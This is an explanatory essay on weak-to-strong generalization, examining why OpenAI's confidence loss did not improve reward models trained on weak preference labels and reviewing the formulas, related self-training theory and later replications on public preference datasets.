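# Why self-confidence objectives failed to improve weak-to-strong reward modeling

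## The weak-to-strong experiment and the reported failure on preference data

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a large language model, fine-tuned on the answers of a smaller and less accurate model, becomes more accurate than the smaller model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named the effect in December 2023 in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. People may one day have to train AI systems whose work they cannot check, and nobody could study that problem directly. As a stand-in, the researchers used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman system, then measured how much of the large model's ability the small one could bring out.

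They also tried several ways to bring out more of the large model's ability. The most effective on ordinary language tasks was a confidence loss, an extra term in the training objective that pulls the large model toward its own current predictions, even where these contradict the small model's labels. The same method did not work on the data that OpenAI used to teach ChatGPT which responses people prefer. This failure matters because developers rely on this kind of preference data to align chatbots in practice. No published experiment isolates the cause, and the first question is how much OpenAI disclosed about the failure.

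### Supervisor, student and ceiling

Each experiment involves three trained models. The weak supervisor is a small pretrained model that Burns and colleagues fine-tuned on true labels, usually on half of a dataset. They then ran it on the other half and used its predictions as the weak labels. On most tasks these labels are probabilities, so a weak label of 0.8 means the supervisor gave "yes" an 80 percent chance. The strong student is a larger pretrained model fine-tuned on the weak labels alone. The third model is the same large pretrained model fine-tuned on true labels instead. Its accuracy, called the strong ceiling, shows what the student could have reached.

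All of these models came from one family that shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. They had no chat training and covered seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The family does not include GPT-2 or GPT-3.5 themselves, so a "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small model from this family with roughly GPT-2's ability.

A student could learn to copy its supervisor, mistakes included, since the training objective rewards this. Pretraining gave reason to hope it would do better. A model pretrained on a large amount of text should already have some usable representation of whether a review is positive or an answer is correct, so the weak labels would only have to indicate which of its representations the task calls for.

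To compare results across tasks, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) ÷ (strong ceiling − supervisor accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60 percent of test examples right, the student 75 percent and the ceiling model 90 percent. The student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 0.5, or 50 percent. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor, 1 if it matches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor. When the gap between supervisor and ceiling is narrow, small changes in student accuracy have a large effect on the PGR. With a supervisor at 62 percent and a ceiling at 70, a change of one percentage point, which may be only noise, moves the PGR by 12.5 points.

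### Reward models and preference pairs

In 2023, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was the standard way to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. People compare responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a reward model on these comparisons, then use its scores in place of human judgments to train the assistant. Burns and colleagues stopped at the reward model and measured only its accuracy, which is how often it ranked a pair of responses the way the human labeler had.

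One example in their dataset consists of a dialogue, two candidate responses, and a label that is 1 if the labeler preferred the second response and 0 otherwise. The reward model does not process the two responses together. It takes the dialogue with the first response and outputs a single number, r₁, then takes the dialogue with the second response and outputs r₂. The sigmoid function, written σ, turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

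P(second response preferred) = σ(r₂ − r₁) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r₂ − r₁)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If the second response leads by 1, the probability is about 0.73; if it leads by 2, about 0.88; and if it trails by 2, about 0.12. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns every competitor a hidden strength and uses the difference between two strengths to determine the odds of one beating the other. Adding 5 to every score would not change any of the probabilities, so a reward model's score is meaningful only when compared with another response's score.

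Ordinary reward-model training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the human labels. In the weak-to-strong version, a small reward model first scores both responses, and the sigmoid converts the score difference into a weak label. Where the human label was 1, the student may instead train toward 0.7, or toward 0.3 if the small model ranked the pair incorrectly.

The language tasks have a simpler format. Burns and colleagues converted 22 public benchmarks, on subjects such as sentiment, ethics and commonsense reasoning, into yes-or-no questions with roughly equal numbers of each answer. For instance, they split a multiple-choice science question into separate examples, each pairing the question with one candidate answer to be classified as correct or incorrect. Each example stands alone, and the model classifies it directly.

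### What the 2023 experiments found

Naive fine-tuning, the simplest version of the method, only trains the student on the weak labels. On the language tasks, it recovered more than 20 percent of the gap even when a very weak model supervised a very strong one. The PGR rose with the size of the student and was often above 50 percent for the largest students. This trend is desirable if the aim is to supervise ever stronger systems.

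On ChatGPT preference data, the same procedure usually recovered about 10 percent of the gap and almost never more than 20 percent, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size. The accuracy axis in the plot of reward-model results runs from 60 to 72 percent, compared with 50 to 100 percent for the language tasks, so recovering 10 percent of the gap adds about one percentage point of accuracy at most. On chess puzzles, the study's third task, PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40 percent when supervisor and student were close in size.

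The comparison between language tasks and preferences is imperfect because the training schedules differed. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained for up to two passes through the data and stopped early, at the point where accuracy on held-out weak labels was highest. They trained the reward models for one full pass with no early stopping. This difference probably explains little of the contrast. The researchers found that stopping reward-model training at the ideal moment would typically have added about 5 points of PGR, though this is not a usable method because finding that moment requires true labels.

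With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. On many datasets the student recovered almost the whole performance gap. The gain depended heavily on the difference in size between the two models. For smaller students the confidence loss did slightly worse than naive fine-tuning, and on some datasets it made no difference or hurt performance. In later work with open models on 21 language datasets, the research group EleutherAI saw only "possible signs" of a consistent benefit from a loss of this type.

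The confidence loss is meant to keep a student from copying its supervisor's errors, and students did copy errors on preference data. Under naive fine-tuning, students agreed with their supervisors at a high rate on every kind of task, often at a higher rate than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if the students reproduced some of the mistakes. Reward models also showed this problem during training. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then began to drop well before the end of the single pass through the data. A lack of imitation therefore can't explain why the loss failed on preferences. Correcting the imitation may have offered less benefit there, since stopping training at the ideal point raised PGR by about 5 points on preference data and about 15 on the language tasks.

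### What OpenAI disclosed about the failure

OpenAI stated the failure directly in one sentence of *Weak-to-strong generalization*, the blog post that accompanied the paper on 14 December 2023. OpenAI described the confidence method there as a proof of concept with important limitations; for example, "it still doesn't work on ChatGPT ...". The post contains no figure or explanation for the result.

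The paper itself does not single out the confidence loss as failing on reward modeling. Burns and colleagues wrote that none of their methods worked consistently in all settings, and that in reward modeling especially they were still far from recovering the full gap. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024), in the version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, lists among its limitations poor performance on reward modeling "even with our best methods". Every plot of the confidence loss in the main text concerns language tasks. The main text and the appendices on experimental details and on methods contain no reward-modeling accuracy for this loss, no value for the weight that balances the student's own predictions against the weak labels on that task, and no list of the model sizes involved.

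Bootstrapping is a different method, in which a small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels data for a still larger one. Burns and colleagues stated outright that bootstrapping brought no improvement in reward modeling in preliminary experiments, but they made no equivalent statement about the confidence loss in the body of the paper.

A summary chart near the start of the paper is some indirect evidence. It shows the best method for each kind of task: the confidence loss for language, bootstrapping for chess, and generative fine-tuning for reward modeling. Generative fine-tuning is an extra round of ordinary language-model training on the ChatGPT conversations, without the human preferences. The chart fits the blog post, because a large gain from the confidence loss on preference data would probably have appeared there.

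An appendix plot in the 2024 version by Burns and colleagues shows how often reward-model students of different sizes agree with their supervisors on preference pairs. Its caption refers readers to the matching plot for language tasks, which covers students trained with and without the confidence loss, but the reward-model plot's legend lists only one kind of student, so it appears to cover naive training alone. Agreement rates for the confidence loss would have been useful because they could distinguish two failures. Unchanged agreement would mean that the loss failed to move the student away from its supervisor, while lower agreement without higher accuracy would mean that the student was departing from its supervisor in the wrong places.

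OpenAI's code repository, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), re-implements the experiment for yes-or-no classification and includes the confidence loss, with a warning that the settings differ from those in the paper. One of the stored result plots has the file name "anthropic_hh", which matches Anthropic's public dataset of human judgments about helpful and harmless responses, so somebody seems to have run the code on at least one set of preference data. But the repository's plotting notebook lists only GPT-2 and Qwen models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. Results for those models on Anthropic's data could not supply the missing numbers for the GPT-4 family on ChatGPT's data.

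The claim that the confidence loss "failed" on reward modeling therefore rests on one unquantified sentence about a private dataset. The sentence leaves unclear whether accuracy fell below that of naive fine-tuning or stayed the same. A clear drop would suggest that the student's own predictions were misleading. No change could mean that those predictions added nothing to the weak labels, or that there was an effect too small to detect in a gap of a few percentage points.

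The amount of tuning for reward modeling is also unknown. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues tuned the settings of their methods on smaller models and on 8 of the 22 datasets, then applied them to the rest. They may have tuned as much for reward modeling, or they may have reused the language settings and stopped when these did not help.

The missing model sizes could matter more than either. On the language tasks, the confidence loss helped when the student was far larger than the supervisor, but slightly hurt smaller students. The summary chart uses GPT-4 as the student for language and chess, but only a GPT-3.5-level student for reward modeling. If OpenAI tried the loss on preference data only with students smaller than GPT-4, part of the failure might come from the same size effect and have little to do with human preferences. This is speculation, but the published results don't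 rule it out.

The researchers did list a related question as unsolved: why naive fine-tuning worked so poorly for reward models and so well on language tasks. In 2024 Burns and colleagues also conjectured that pretrained base models may not represent the comparison of two responses naturally or saliently. Both the question and the conjecture concern the low baseline. A student could start from a low baseline and still improve under the confidence loss, so explaining the 10 percent figure does not necessarily explain why the loss failed to raise it.

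Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment because the preference data is a proprietary mixture of the datasets that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The results also date from 2023, when GPT-4 was the strongest student model available to the team. To study whether the confidence loss fails on human preferences in general, other researchers have had to use other models and public data.

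## How the confidence loss works and when it can help

Burns and colleagues published the formula and training schedule of the confidence loss in an appendix. Readers can use them to work out when the loss overrides a weak label and when doing so raises accuracy.

### The formula and its settings

Cross-entropy is the standard measure of how badly a predicted probability fits a target. If the student gives "yes" a probability p and the target is y, then

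CE(p, y) = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Cross-entropy is smallest when p equals y, so training moves the prediction toward the target. In naive fine-tuning the target is the weak label, w. The confidence loss adds a second cross-entropy with a different target, the self-label s, which is the student's own current prediction rounded to 0 or 1:

L = (1 − α) · CE(p, w) + α · CE(p, s)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the self-label counts. Because cross-entropy is linear in its target, the two terms add up to a single cross-entropy against a blended target:

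L = CE(p, (1 − α) · w + α · s)

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.2, the student gives it 0.6, and α is 0.75. The student's prediction rounds to 1, so the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8. The confidence loss therefore pushes the student up from 0.6 toward 0.8, whereas naive fine-tuning would pull it down toward the weak label of 0.2. With α at 0.5, the target would be 0.6 and the student's prediction would not change.

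Burns and colleagues set the maximum α to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for all others. They raised α linearly from 0 to that maximum over the first 20 percent of training, so every student began with something close to naive fine-tuning. Some of the largest students' greater benefit from the loss may therefore come from their higher α rather than their size.

To round the student's predictions, Burns and colleagues used an adaptive threshold, set in each batch so that exactly half of the self-labels were 1. In a batch of 32, the size they used for language tasks, the 16 examples with the highest predictions got a 1 and the other 16 got a 0. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, a student that leaned toward "yes" on nearly everything would get "yes" as its self-label on nearly everything, and training would strengthen the lean.

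This adds a small error because a random batch from a balanced dataset rarely contains exactly 16 true "yes" examples. The number is off by about 2.2 on average, so even a perfect student would get the wrong self-label on about 7 percent of examples. The adaptive threshold made little difference for most datasets and pairs of models, though it helped significantly in a few settings. For unbalanced data, the researchers advised estimating the share of "yes" examples from the weak labels. Preference pairs raise a separate issue, since swapping the two responses turns a 1 into a 0.

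### Why early predictions carry so much weight

With a fixed cut-off of 0.5, once α reaches 0.5, the weak label on an example can no longer pull the student across the cut-off on that example. Burns and colleagues did not spell this out, but it follows from the formula for the blended target. If the student's prediction is above the cut-off, the self-label is 1 and the target is (1 − α)w + α. This is never lower than α, so it is at least 0.5 even if the supervisor is certain that the answer is "no". If the prediction is below the cut-off, the self-label is 0 and the target is (1 − α)w, which is at most 0.5.

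With a weak label of 0.2 and α at 0.75, a student that starts above 0.5 moves toward 0.8, and one that starts below 0.5 moves toward 0.05. The weak label still affects how confident the student becomes, but the student's answer depends on whether it started above or below 0.5.

Early in training, the weak label has more influence. It can overturn a prediction just above 0.5 if w is less than (0.5 − α) ÷ (1 − α). That limit is 0.5 when α is 0, one third when α is 0.25, and one sixth when α is 0.4. For the largest students, α passed 0.5 two thirds of the way through the warm-up, or about 13 percent of the way through training. Language tasks used two passes through the data, so a student had by then seen only about a quarter of the examples. On the rest, the student's first prediction already determined which side of 0.5 the training target fell on, and that prediction came from pretraining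 and what the student had learned on earlier examples. If the single pass through the preference data followed the same schedule, which is unknown, a large student would have seen about 87 percent of the pairs after the weak label could no longer overturn its predictions.

A locked-in answer can still change, because all examples share the same model weights. Training on one example also changes the predictions on similar ones, so a student that is wrong about one film review may change its answer after learning from others. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) relies on this kind of effect to explain how a model can outperform its labels. If most wrongly labeled examples have many correctly labeled neighbors, those neighbors can correct the errors. The adaptive threshold also loosens the lock. In a batch where the median prediction is 0.7, a student at 0.6 gets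 a self-label of 0 and, with the same weak label of 0.2, a target of 0.05.

Whether early predictions deserve this much weight depends on what models learn first. In *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) noted that image classifiers tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones. Burns and colleagues often saw a similar order on language tasks, where students first generalized beyond the supervisor and then began to learn its errors. A loss that holds a student to its early answers would help in such cases, and the measurements fit this account. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, stopping training at the ideal point rather than the one chosen with weak labels added about 15 points of PGR under naive fine-tuning, but only about 5 under the confidence loss, because the loss had already prevented much of the late decline.

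The order is different when the errors are easy to learn. Burns and colleagues made artificial weak labels with the same accuracy as the real ones, for example by flipping the labels of the longest prompts, and found that students learned this pattern much faster. In a more extreme test, they added a sentence to each prompt that gave the supervisor's answer, so the student could easily copy it. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with naive fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, with an uncertainty of 0.108 on the last figure. This is likely because the student's prediction had become a copy of the weak label, so the self-label would only repeat the supervisor's mistakes.

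### When disagreement raises accuracy

For questions with two possible answers, a short calculation gives the effect of disagreement with the supervisor on a student's accuracy. Let d be the share of test examples on which student and supervisor give different answers, and let q be the share of those disagreements on which the student is right. Where the two agree, they are both right or both wrong, so these examples contribute nothing to the difference in accuracy. Where they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The student gains dq and the supervisor d(1 − q), which gives

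student accuracy − supervisor accuracy = d(2q − 1)

The break-even point is q = 50 percent. Above it, disagreement helps; below it, the student would do better to copy.

Two hypothetical cases show how q can vary. In the first, a student leads its supervisor by 15 points and disagrees with it on 25 percent of examples. Then 2q − 1 = 0.6, so the student is right on 80 percent of disagreements. In the second, the student leads by 1 point and disagrees on 15 percent of examples, so q is about 53 percent. The first case resembles a language task that went well. The second has roughly the lead that naive fine-tuning produced on ChatGPT preference data, but the 15 percent disagreement rate is an assumption. If the rate were 5 percent, the same lead would put q at 60 percent.

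If the confidence loss makes each student disagree on another 10 percent of examples, and the student is right as often in the new disagreements as in the old ones, the first student gains 6 points of accuracy. The second gains about two thirds of a point, which would be hard to distinguish from noise. The student may well be right less often in the new disagreements, since it probably departs first from the labels that it finds least plausible. The first student would still benefit after some decline from 80 percent, but a small drop from 53 percent would make the loss harmful to the second.

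Burns and colleagues found that on language tasks, the confidence loss significantly reduced the student's agreement with its supervisor, and that most of the reduction came from examples the supervisor had labeled incorrectly. In a few of the most successful settings, the student agreed with the true labels more often than with its supervisor.

A student's disagreement with its supervisor guarantees improvement under certain conditions. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves this for students that predict a number, with errors measured as squared differences. The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit, which is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the weak labels. Training picks the function closest to the supervisor's from the set available to the student. The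 result holds if that set contains the true function and is convex, meaning that any blend of two functions in the set is also in it. The lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth then meet at a right angle or wider, and the result follows from a version of Pythagoras's theorem. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to classification with cross-entropy.

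Neither the assumptions nor the conclusion of Charikar and colleagues' theorem carry over easily to the confidence loss. In the theorem, the student's predictions differ from the supervisor's labels because the student cannot represent the supervisor's errors, and the training objective contains no extra term. The confidence loss instead creates disagreement by making the student's own predictions part of the target, whether or not they are right. The theorem also requires that the student's pretrained representation can express the true answer, at least approximately. If the best available function is at a distance ε from the truth, an error term that grows with √ε weakens the guarantee, which could become empty on a task that the student represents poorly.

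### Older methods that train on their own predictions

Training a model on its own output is much older than language models. Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, traced the idea to David Yarowsky's 1995 work on distinguishing the meanings of ambiguous words. His program learned from a few labeled sentences, labeled more itself and learned from those, a procedure now called self-training. In the mid-2000s, Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio proposed entropy minimization, which penalizes a classifier for uncertain predictions on unlabeled examples and works best when the classes overlap little.

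Reed and colleagues applied the idea to labeled examples, some with wrong labels. They blended each label with the model's current prediction, as the confidence loss does, and called this bootstrapping. OpenAI used the same term for a different method, which involved a chain of ever larger models. Reed and colleagues' "hard" version rounds the prediction before blending, while their "soft" version uses the probability unchanged. They noted that the soft version is equivalent to entropy minimization.

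Reed and colleagues' loss differs from OpenAI's mainly in how much weight it gives the model's own prediction. On handwritten digits with corrupted labels, they got the best results when the prediction made up 20 percent of the target in the hard version and 5 percent in the soft version. At those weights a firm label can always outweigh the prediction, so the lock described above never forms. They also started from a network they had already trained on the labels, and they warned that too much skepticism toward the labels could produce a "delusional agent". OpenAI gave the student's prediction 50 or 75 percent of the target and started from a pretrained language model. This approach makes sense only if pretraining has already given the student good answers.

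Their hard version generally did better than the soft one. In classifying emotions in photographs of faces, where people's labels are subjective, accuracy rose from 85.3 percent to 86.8 with the hard version and 85.6 with the soft. The gain was far larger in detecting people in images, where the labels missed many of them. Average precision, a combined measure of missed and false detections, rose from 30.9 to 44.6 percent with the hard version. *L2B* (2022), which proposes a way to learn the weights during training, reports that the original method is sensitive to its weight and that the best value changes with the share of wrong labels. A weight chosen on language tasks could therefore be wrong for preference data.

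Success against random label noise is also poor evidence that a method will work with weak supervision, because a small model's mistakes follow patterns that a student may be able to learn. Burns and colleagues showed the difference on science questions, using simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal features. The student became substantially more accurate than its labels when the errors were random flips, but it improved very little when equally accurate labels came from a supervisor it could imitate perfectly.

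### How accurate the starting predictions must be

Several theorems state when self-training improves a classifier. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, assumed that fewer than one third of the starting labels are wrong in every class. They also assumed that the data within a class is well connected: for any small group of examples, the examples similar to a member of the group must together be more than three times as numerous as the group itself. This factor is called expansion. Finally, few examples may lie close to a different class. If μ is the share that do, the new classifier's error is bounded by

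new error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × starting error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

Here c is the smaller of the expansion factor and 1 divided by the highest error rate in any class. If the starting labels are wrong on 20 percent of each class and the expansion factor is at least 5, then c is 5 and the error after self-training is at most 10 percent plus 2.5μ.

A preference supervisor with 62 percent accuracy is wrong on 38 percent of pairs, so it falls outside the theorem, which requires an error rate below one third. But Burns and colleagues also used weak labels with about 60 percent accuracy on other tasks, so this condition does not cleanly separate preferences from the tasks where the loss helped. The method that Wei and colleagues analyzed also penalizes the classifier when a small change to the input changes its prediction. This penalty lets correct labels fix the predictions on similar, mislabeled examples,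 and OpenAI's confidence loss has no such penalty. In a separate experiment, OpenAI's researchers tried to make students consistent across rephrased inputs, but saw no improvement on the language datasets they selected.

Frei, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models*, dropped the consistency penalty but assumed much simpler data, with one round cluster of points for each of two classes. They proved that a linear classifier trained repeatedly on its own labels gets as close as desired to the best possible accuracy if its initial error is below a fixed constant. This constant shrinks as the data spreads out, and their definitions imply that it is at most 1/(72π), or about 0.4 percent, because total probability cannot exceed 1. The proof therefore covers only classifiers that start with more than 99.5 percent accuracy, though self-training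 may also succeed from a much worse start.

Bad starting predictions can also do harm. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020) considers a classifier that relies partly on a feature that correlated with the right answer in earlier data but no longer does. If the classifier is already fairly accurate and the data meets certain conditions, entropy minimization removes its reliance on that feature. Otherwise, it can increase that reliance. Burns and colleagues cited this paper and the one by Wei and colleagues as showing that self-training can reduce a supervisor's bias, which is correct under the stated conditions. Neither paper gives a threshold for fine-tuning a language model on weak labels.

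### Variants and results on language tasks

Burns and colleagues tried other ways to encourage confidence. Two of them reward the student for moving its prediction away from 0.5, one through the squared distance from 0.5 and the other through entropy. (The entropy formula in the appendix has its sign reversed, so minimizing it as printed would make the student less confident.) Both helped in early experiments in which the researchers trained only a simple classifier on the model's frozen features. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole model, these losses generally did worse than the main confidence loss. They also gave negative results on highly unbalanced data.

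An entropy loss affects an uncertain student differently. In the earlier example, with a weak label of 0.2, a student at 0.6 and α at 0.75, the main loss pushes the student up toward 0.8. An entropy term with the same weight is too weak near 0.5 to outweigh the supervisor's label, so the student moves down toward 0.2. It would keep its answer only if it had started above about 0.67. The entropy loss therefore preserves confident predictions and lets the supervisor's labels decide uncertain cases, whereas the main loss can turn a slight preference into a confident prediction.

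A third variant multiplies the probabilities that the supervisor and the student assign to each answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With the same numbers, "yes" gets 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and "no" gets 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, for a target of about 0.27. Here the weak label always determines the direction in which the student moves, though a confident student moves less. This product loss consistently beat naive fine-tuning on the two language tasks Burns and colleagues tried, but performed poorly compared with the main loss. Using the geometric mean instead of the product did not improve the results. The product loss needs no batch-wide threshold, so the researchers thought it might suit tasks in which a model generates text.

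The version that let the student's predictions change its labels the most when it was uncertain therefore worked best on language tasks. This would make sense if the student's low-confidence predictions were usually correct on those tasks. The same feature would hurt performance on a task where those predictions were close to guesses. The evidence is thin, because Burns and colleagues described these experiments as preliminary and did not fully tune the alternatives.

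The main loss helped little or did some harm on language datasets where, as Burns and colleagues noted, larger models did worse than smaller ones even with true labels. A large student's own predictions may be misleading on such data, and if so, reinforcing them would make its performance worse.

EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with open models, using Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters as the supervisor and Llama 3 with 8 billion as the student. It set α at 0.5 and placed the cut-off at the median of the student's last 32 predictions. It measured how well each model ranked "yes" examples above "no" examples, rather than accuracy. The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets that remained after EleutherAI excluded four on which every model was nearly perfect.

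If the two loss functions were equally good, luck alone would produce 16 or more wins in 21 about 1.3 percent of the time. But EleutherAI's tests, which account for the size of the differences, gave weaker evidence, with p-values of 0.135 and 0.079. Some of the five defeats must therefore have been large compared with the typical win. A modest effect is also consistent with the original experiments, because EleutherAI roughly estimates that its two models correspond to a part of OpenAI's size range where the confidence loss made little difference. For the same reason, the replication neither confirms nor contradicts the large gains that OpenAI reported for GPT-4.

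In the same experiments, an entropy loss did not convincingly outperform cross-entropy, and neither did a loss that skipped every example on which the student was already confident. EleutherAI also tested plain self-training, in which a trained student relabeled the data for a fresh copy of itself. Two rounds brought no consistent improvement. The researchers expected that with many more rounds, the student might settle on whatever pattern was most salient to it, even one unrelated to the task.

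## Later tests of confidence objectives on open preference datasets

At least three studies have tried the confidence loss on public preference data. One found slight gains, one found gains on one dataset but not on another, and the largest found that the loss hurt performance as often as it helped. None found an improvement close to what OpenAI reported for its largest students on language tasks. But all three used students no more than about twelve times the size of their supervisors. EleutherAI roughly estimated that, even in OpenAI's language experiments, the loss made little difference for pairs this close in size.

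### Slight gains with a small weight

In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 students on labels from smaller GPT-2 models. They tested the confidence loss on CAI-Harmless, a set of response pairs from Anthropic's constitutional AI project, which used AI feedback to make models less harmful. Each student was trained for one pass over 4,000 pairs and tested on another 4,000. The researchers ran each experiment three times with different random seeds.

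They set α, the share of the training target that comes from the student's own rounded prediction, to 0.2, expecting the confidence term to be unstable in their small batches of 16 pairs. With this weight, they found that the loss "slightly enhances" the student's performance over plain cross-entropy. The size of the gain is hard to establish because they show accuracies only as bars and put the two losses in separate charts.

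This method gave the student's own predictions much less weight than OpenAI's did. With α at 0.2 and a cut-off of 0.5, any weak label below 0.375 can still reverse the answer of a student that leans slightly toward 1. Such a student keeps its answer against the supervisor only when the weak label is between 0.375 and 0.5. A slight gain at this weight is weak evidence about the effect at OpenAI's 50 or 75 percent.

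### Gains on human judgments, losses on CAI-Harmless

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, used settings closer to OpenAI's, with maximum weights of 0.5 and 0.75 and the adaptive threshold. They tested six pairs of models from the GPT-2 and Qwen families, with students of up to 14 billion parameters. Each student again saw 4,000 preference pairs once. The datasets were CAI-Harmless and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human judgments. They ran at least three seeds. The table gives test accuracy in percent, where "plain" means cross-entropy on the weak labels alone.

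| Supervisor → student | CAI-Harmless, plain | CAI-Harmless, confidence | HH-RLHF, plain | HH-RLHF, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 → GPT-2 Medium | 93.05 | 92.81 | 66.15 | 66.21 |
| GPT-2 → GPT-2 Large | 93.88 | 94.51 | 67.69 | 67.73 |
| GPT-2 Medium → GPT-2 Large | 95.47 | 95.40 | 67.93 | 68.08 |
| Qwen 1.8B → Qwen 7B | 96.45 | 96.40 | 68.45 | 68.80 |
| Qwen 1.8B → Qwen 14B | 96.03 | 95.65 | 66.03 | 67.73 |
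| Qwen 7B → Qwen 14B | 96.48 | 96.13 | 67.90 | 69.20 |

On HH-RLHF, the confidence loss improved accuracy in all six comparisons, by 0.6 points on average. Four of the gains were 0.35 points or less, which is at most 14 of the 4,000 test pairs. The other two, of 1.7 and 1.3 points, were for the 14-billion-parameter student. This would fit OpenAI's finding that larger students benefit more, but that student also had an unusually poor baseline. With the same 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor, it did worse than the 7-billion-parameter student under plain cross-entropy, and it was still behind with the confidence loss.

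On CAI-Harmless, the confidence loss did worse in five of the six comparisons, though by less than 0.4 points each time. This dataset bears little resemblance to human preference data, since the models reach 93 to 96 percent accuracy on it but only about two thirds on human preferences. Yao and colleagues' slight gain came from this easier dataset.

Xu and colleagues trained six versions of the confidence loss, combining the two maximum weights with three warm-up lengths, and reported the best one. Plain cross-entropy has no such settings. If all six versions were equally good and chance moved each reported accuracy by about 0.3 points, the best of the six would look almost 0.4 points better than a typical one. That could explain the four small gains on HH-RLHF, though probably not the two larger ones. It also makes the CAI-Harmless result stronger evidence against the confidence loss, since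 even the best of the six versions usually did worse than cross-entropy there.

The formula for the confidence objective printed by Xu and colleagues puts the growing weight on the weak label, so a student would begin by training entirely on its own predictions and shift toward its supervisor's labels later. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI instead increased the weight on the student's predictions. The difference may only be a notation error, because Xu and colleagues wrote that they followed Burns and colleagues, but if their code matches the printed formula, they tested a different method.

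They also tested reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of student and supervisor. With p for the student's prediction and w for the weak label,

RCE = −[p log w + (1 − p) log(1 − w)]

This loss is linear in p, with its minimum at p = 1 when w is above 0.5 and at p = 0 when w is below 0.5. A weak label of 0.6 therefore pushes the student toward complete certainty, though less strongly than a label of 0.9 does. Like the confidence loss, reverse cross-entropy makes the student confident, but the supervisor's label always determines the direction.

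Its results followed almost the same pattern. Reverse cross-entropy beat plain cross-entropy in all six comparisons on HH-RLHF, by about 0.7 points on average, and lost the same five on CAI-Harmless. The gains on HH-RLHF may have little to do with what the student had already learned about preferences. When the student's prediction and the weak label are both close to 0.5, plain cross-entropy changes the prediction only slightly. With 4,000 examples and a single pass, targets further from 0.5 might help whatever their source.

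Xu and colleagues proposed applying reverse cross-entropy to the pairs on which the supervisor is least certain and plain cross-entropy to the rest. This method beat the confidence loss in 11 of the 12 comparisons, though they again reported the best of several versions.

They also gave a theoretical argument for confident students. Their bound uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

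student error ≤ supervisor error − KL(student ‖ supervisor) + ε

All the terms are averages over test examples and the randomness of training. The KL term subtracts the student's uncertainty, so a more certain student can increase the guaranteed gain. But ε grows with the distance between the student and the average of the supervisors that could have produced it. A loss that makes a student more certain of answers its supervisor rejects can increase both terms, and the bound then allows the student to do worse than its supervisor.

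### Twelve comparisons on six datasets

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of the three tests in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to supervise an 8-billion-parameter one, and did the same with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Three of their datasets concern helpfulness and three concern harmlessness. Not all of the labels reflect human choices; UltraFeedback's, for instance, come from GPT-4.

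They trained each supervisor on half of a dataset and each student on the other half, making three passes over the data. They used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains only small matrices added to the model. Their baselines included the confidence loss and SEAM, a method in which the strong model writes rationales to help the weak one label the data. The table gives accuracy on test pairs from the training dataset.

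| Dataset | Models | Supervisor | Ceiling | Naive student | Confidence student | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Llama | 74.03 | 79.34 | 75.74 | 71.91 | −3.83 |
| HelpSteer3 | Qwen | 75.74 | 79.23 | 72.68 | 73.44 | +0.76 |
| Anthropic Helpful | Llama | 69.47 | 72.64 | 72.60 | 71.70 | −0.90 |
| Anthropic Helpful | Qwen | 71.05 | 71.31 | 71.50 | 72.77 | +1.27 |
| UltraFeedback | Llama | 74.94 | 77.31 | 76.68 | 75.93 | −0.75 |
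| UltraFeedback | Qwen | 76.97 | 77.43 | 76.56 | 76.79 | +0.23 |
| Anthropic Harmless | Llama | 70.02 | 72.54 | 73.11 | 73.28 | +0.17 |
| Anthropic Harmless | Qwen | 71.80 | 72.72 | 73.28 | 71.85 | −1.43 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama | 85.92 | 89.28 | 90.83 | 91.00 | +0.17 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Qwen | 87.97 | 88.05 | 88.79 | 89.20 | +0.41 |
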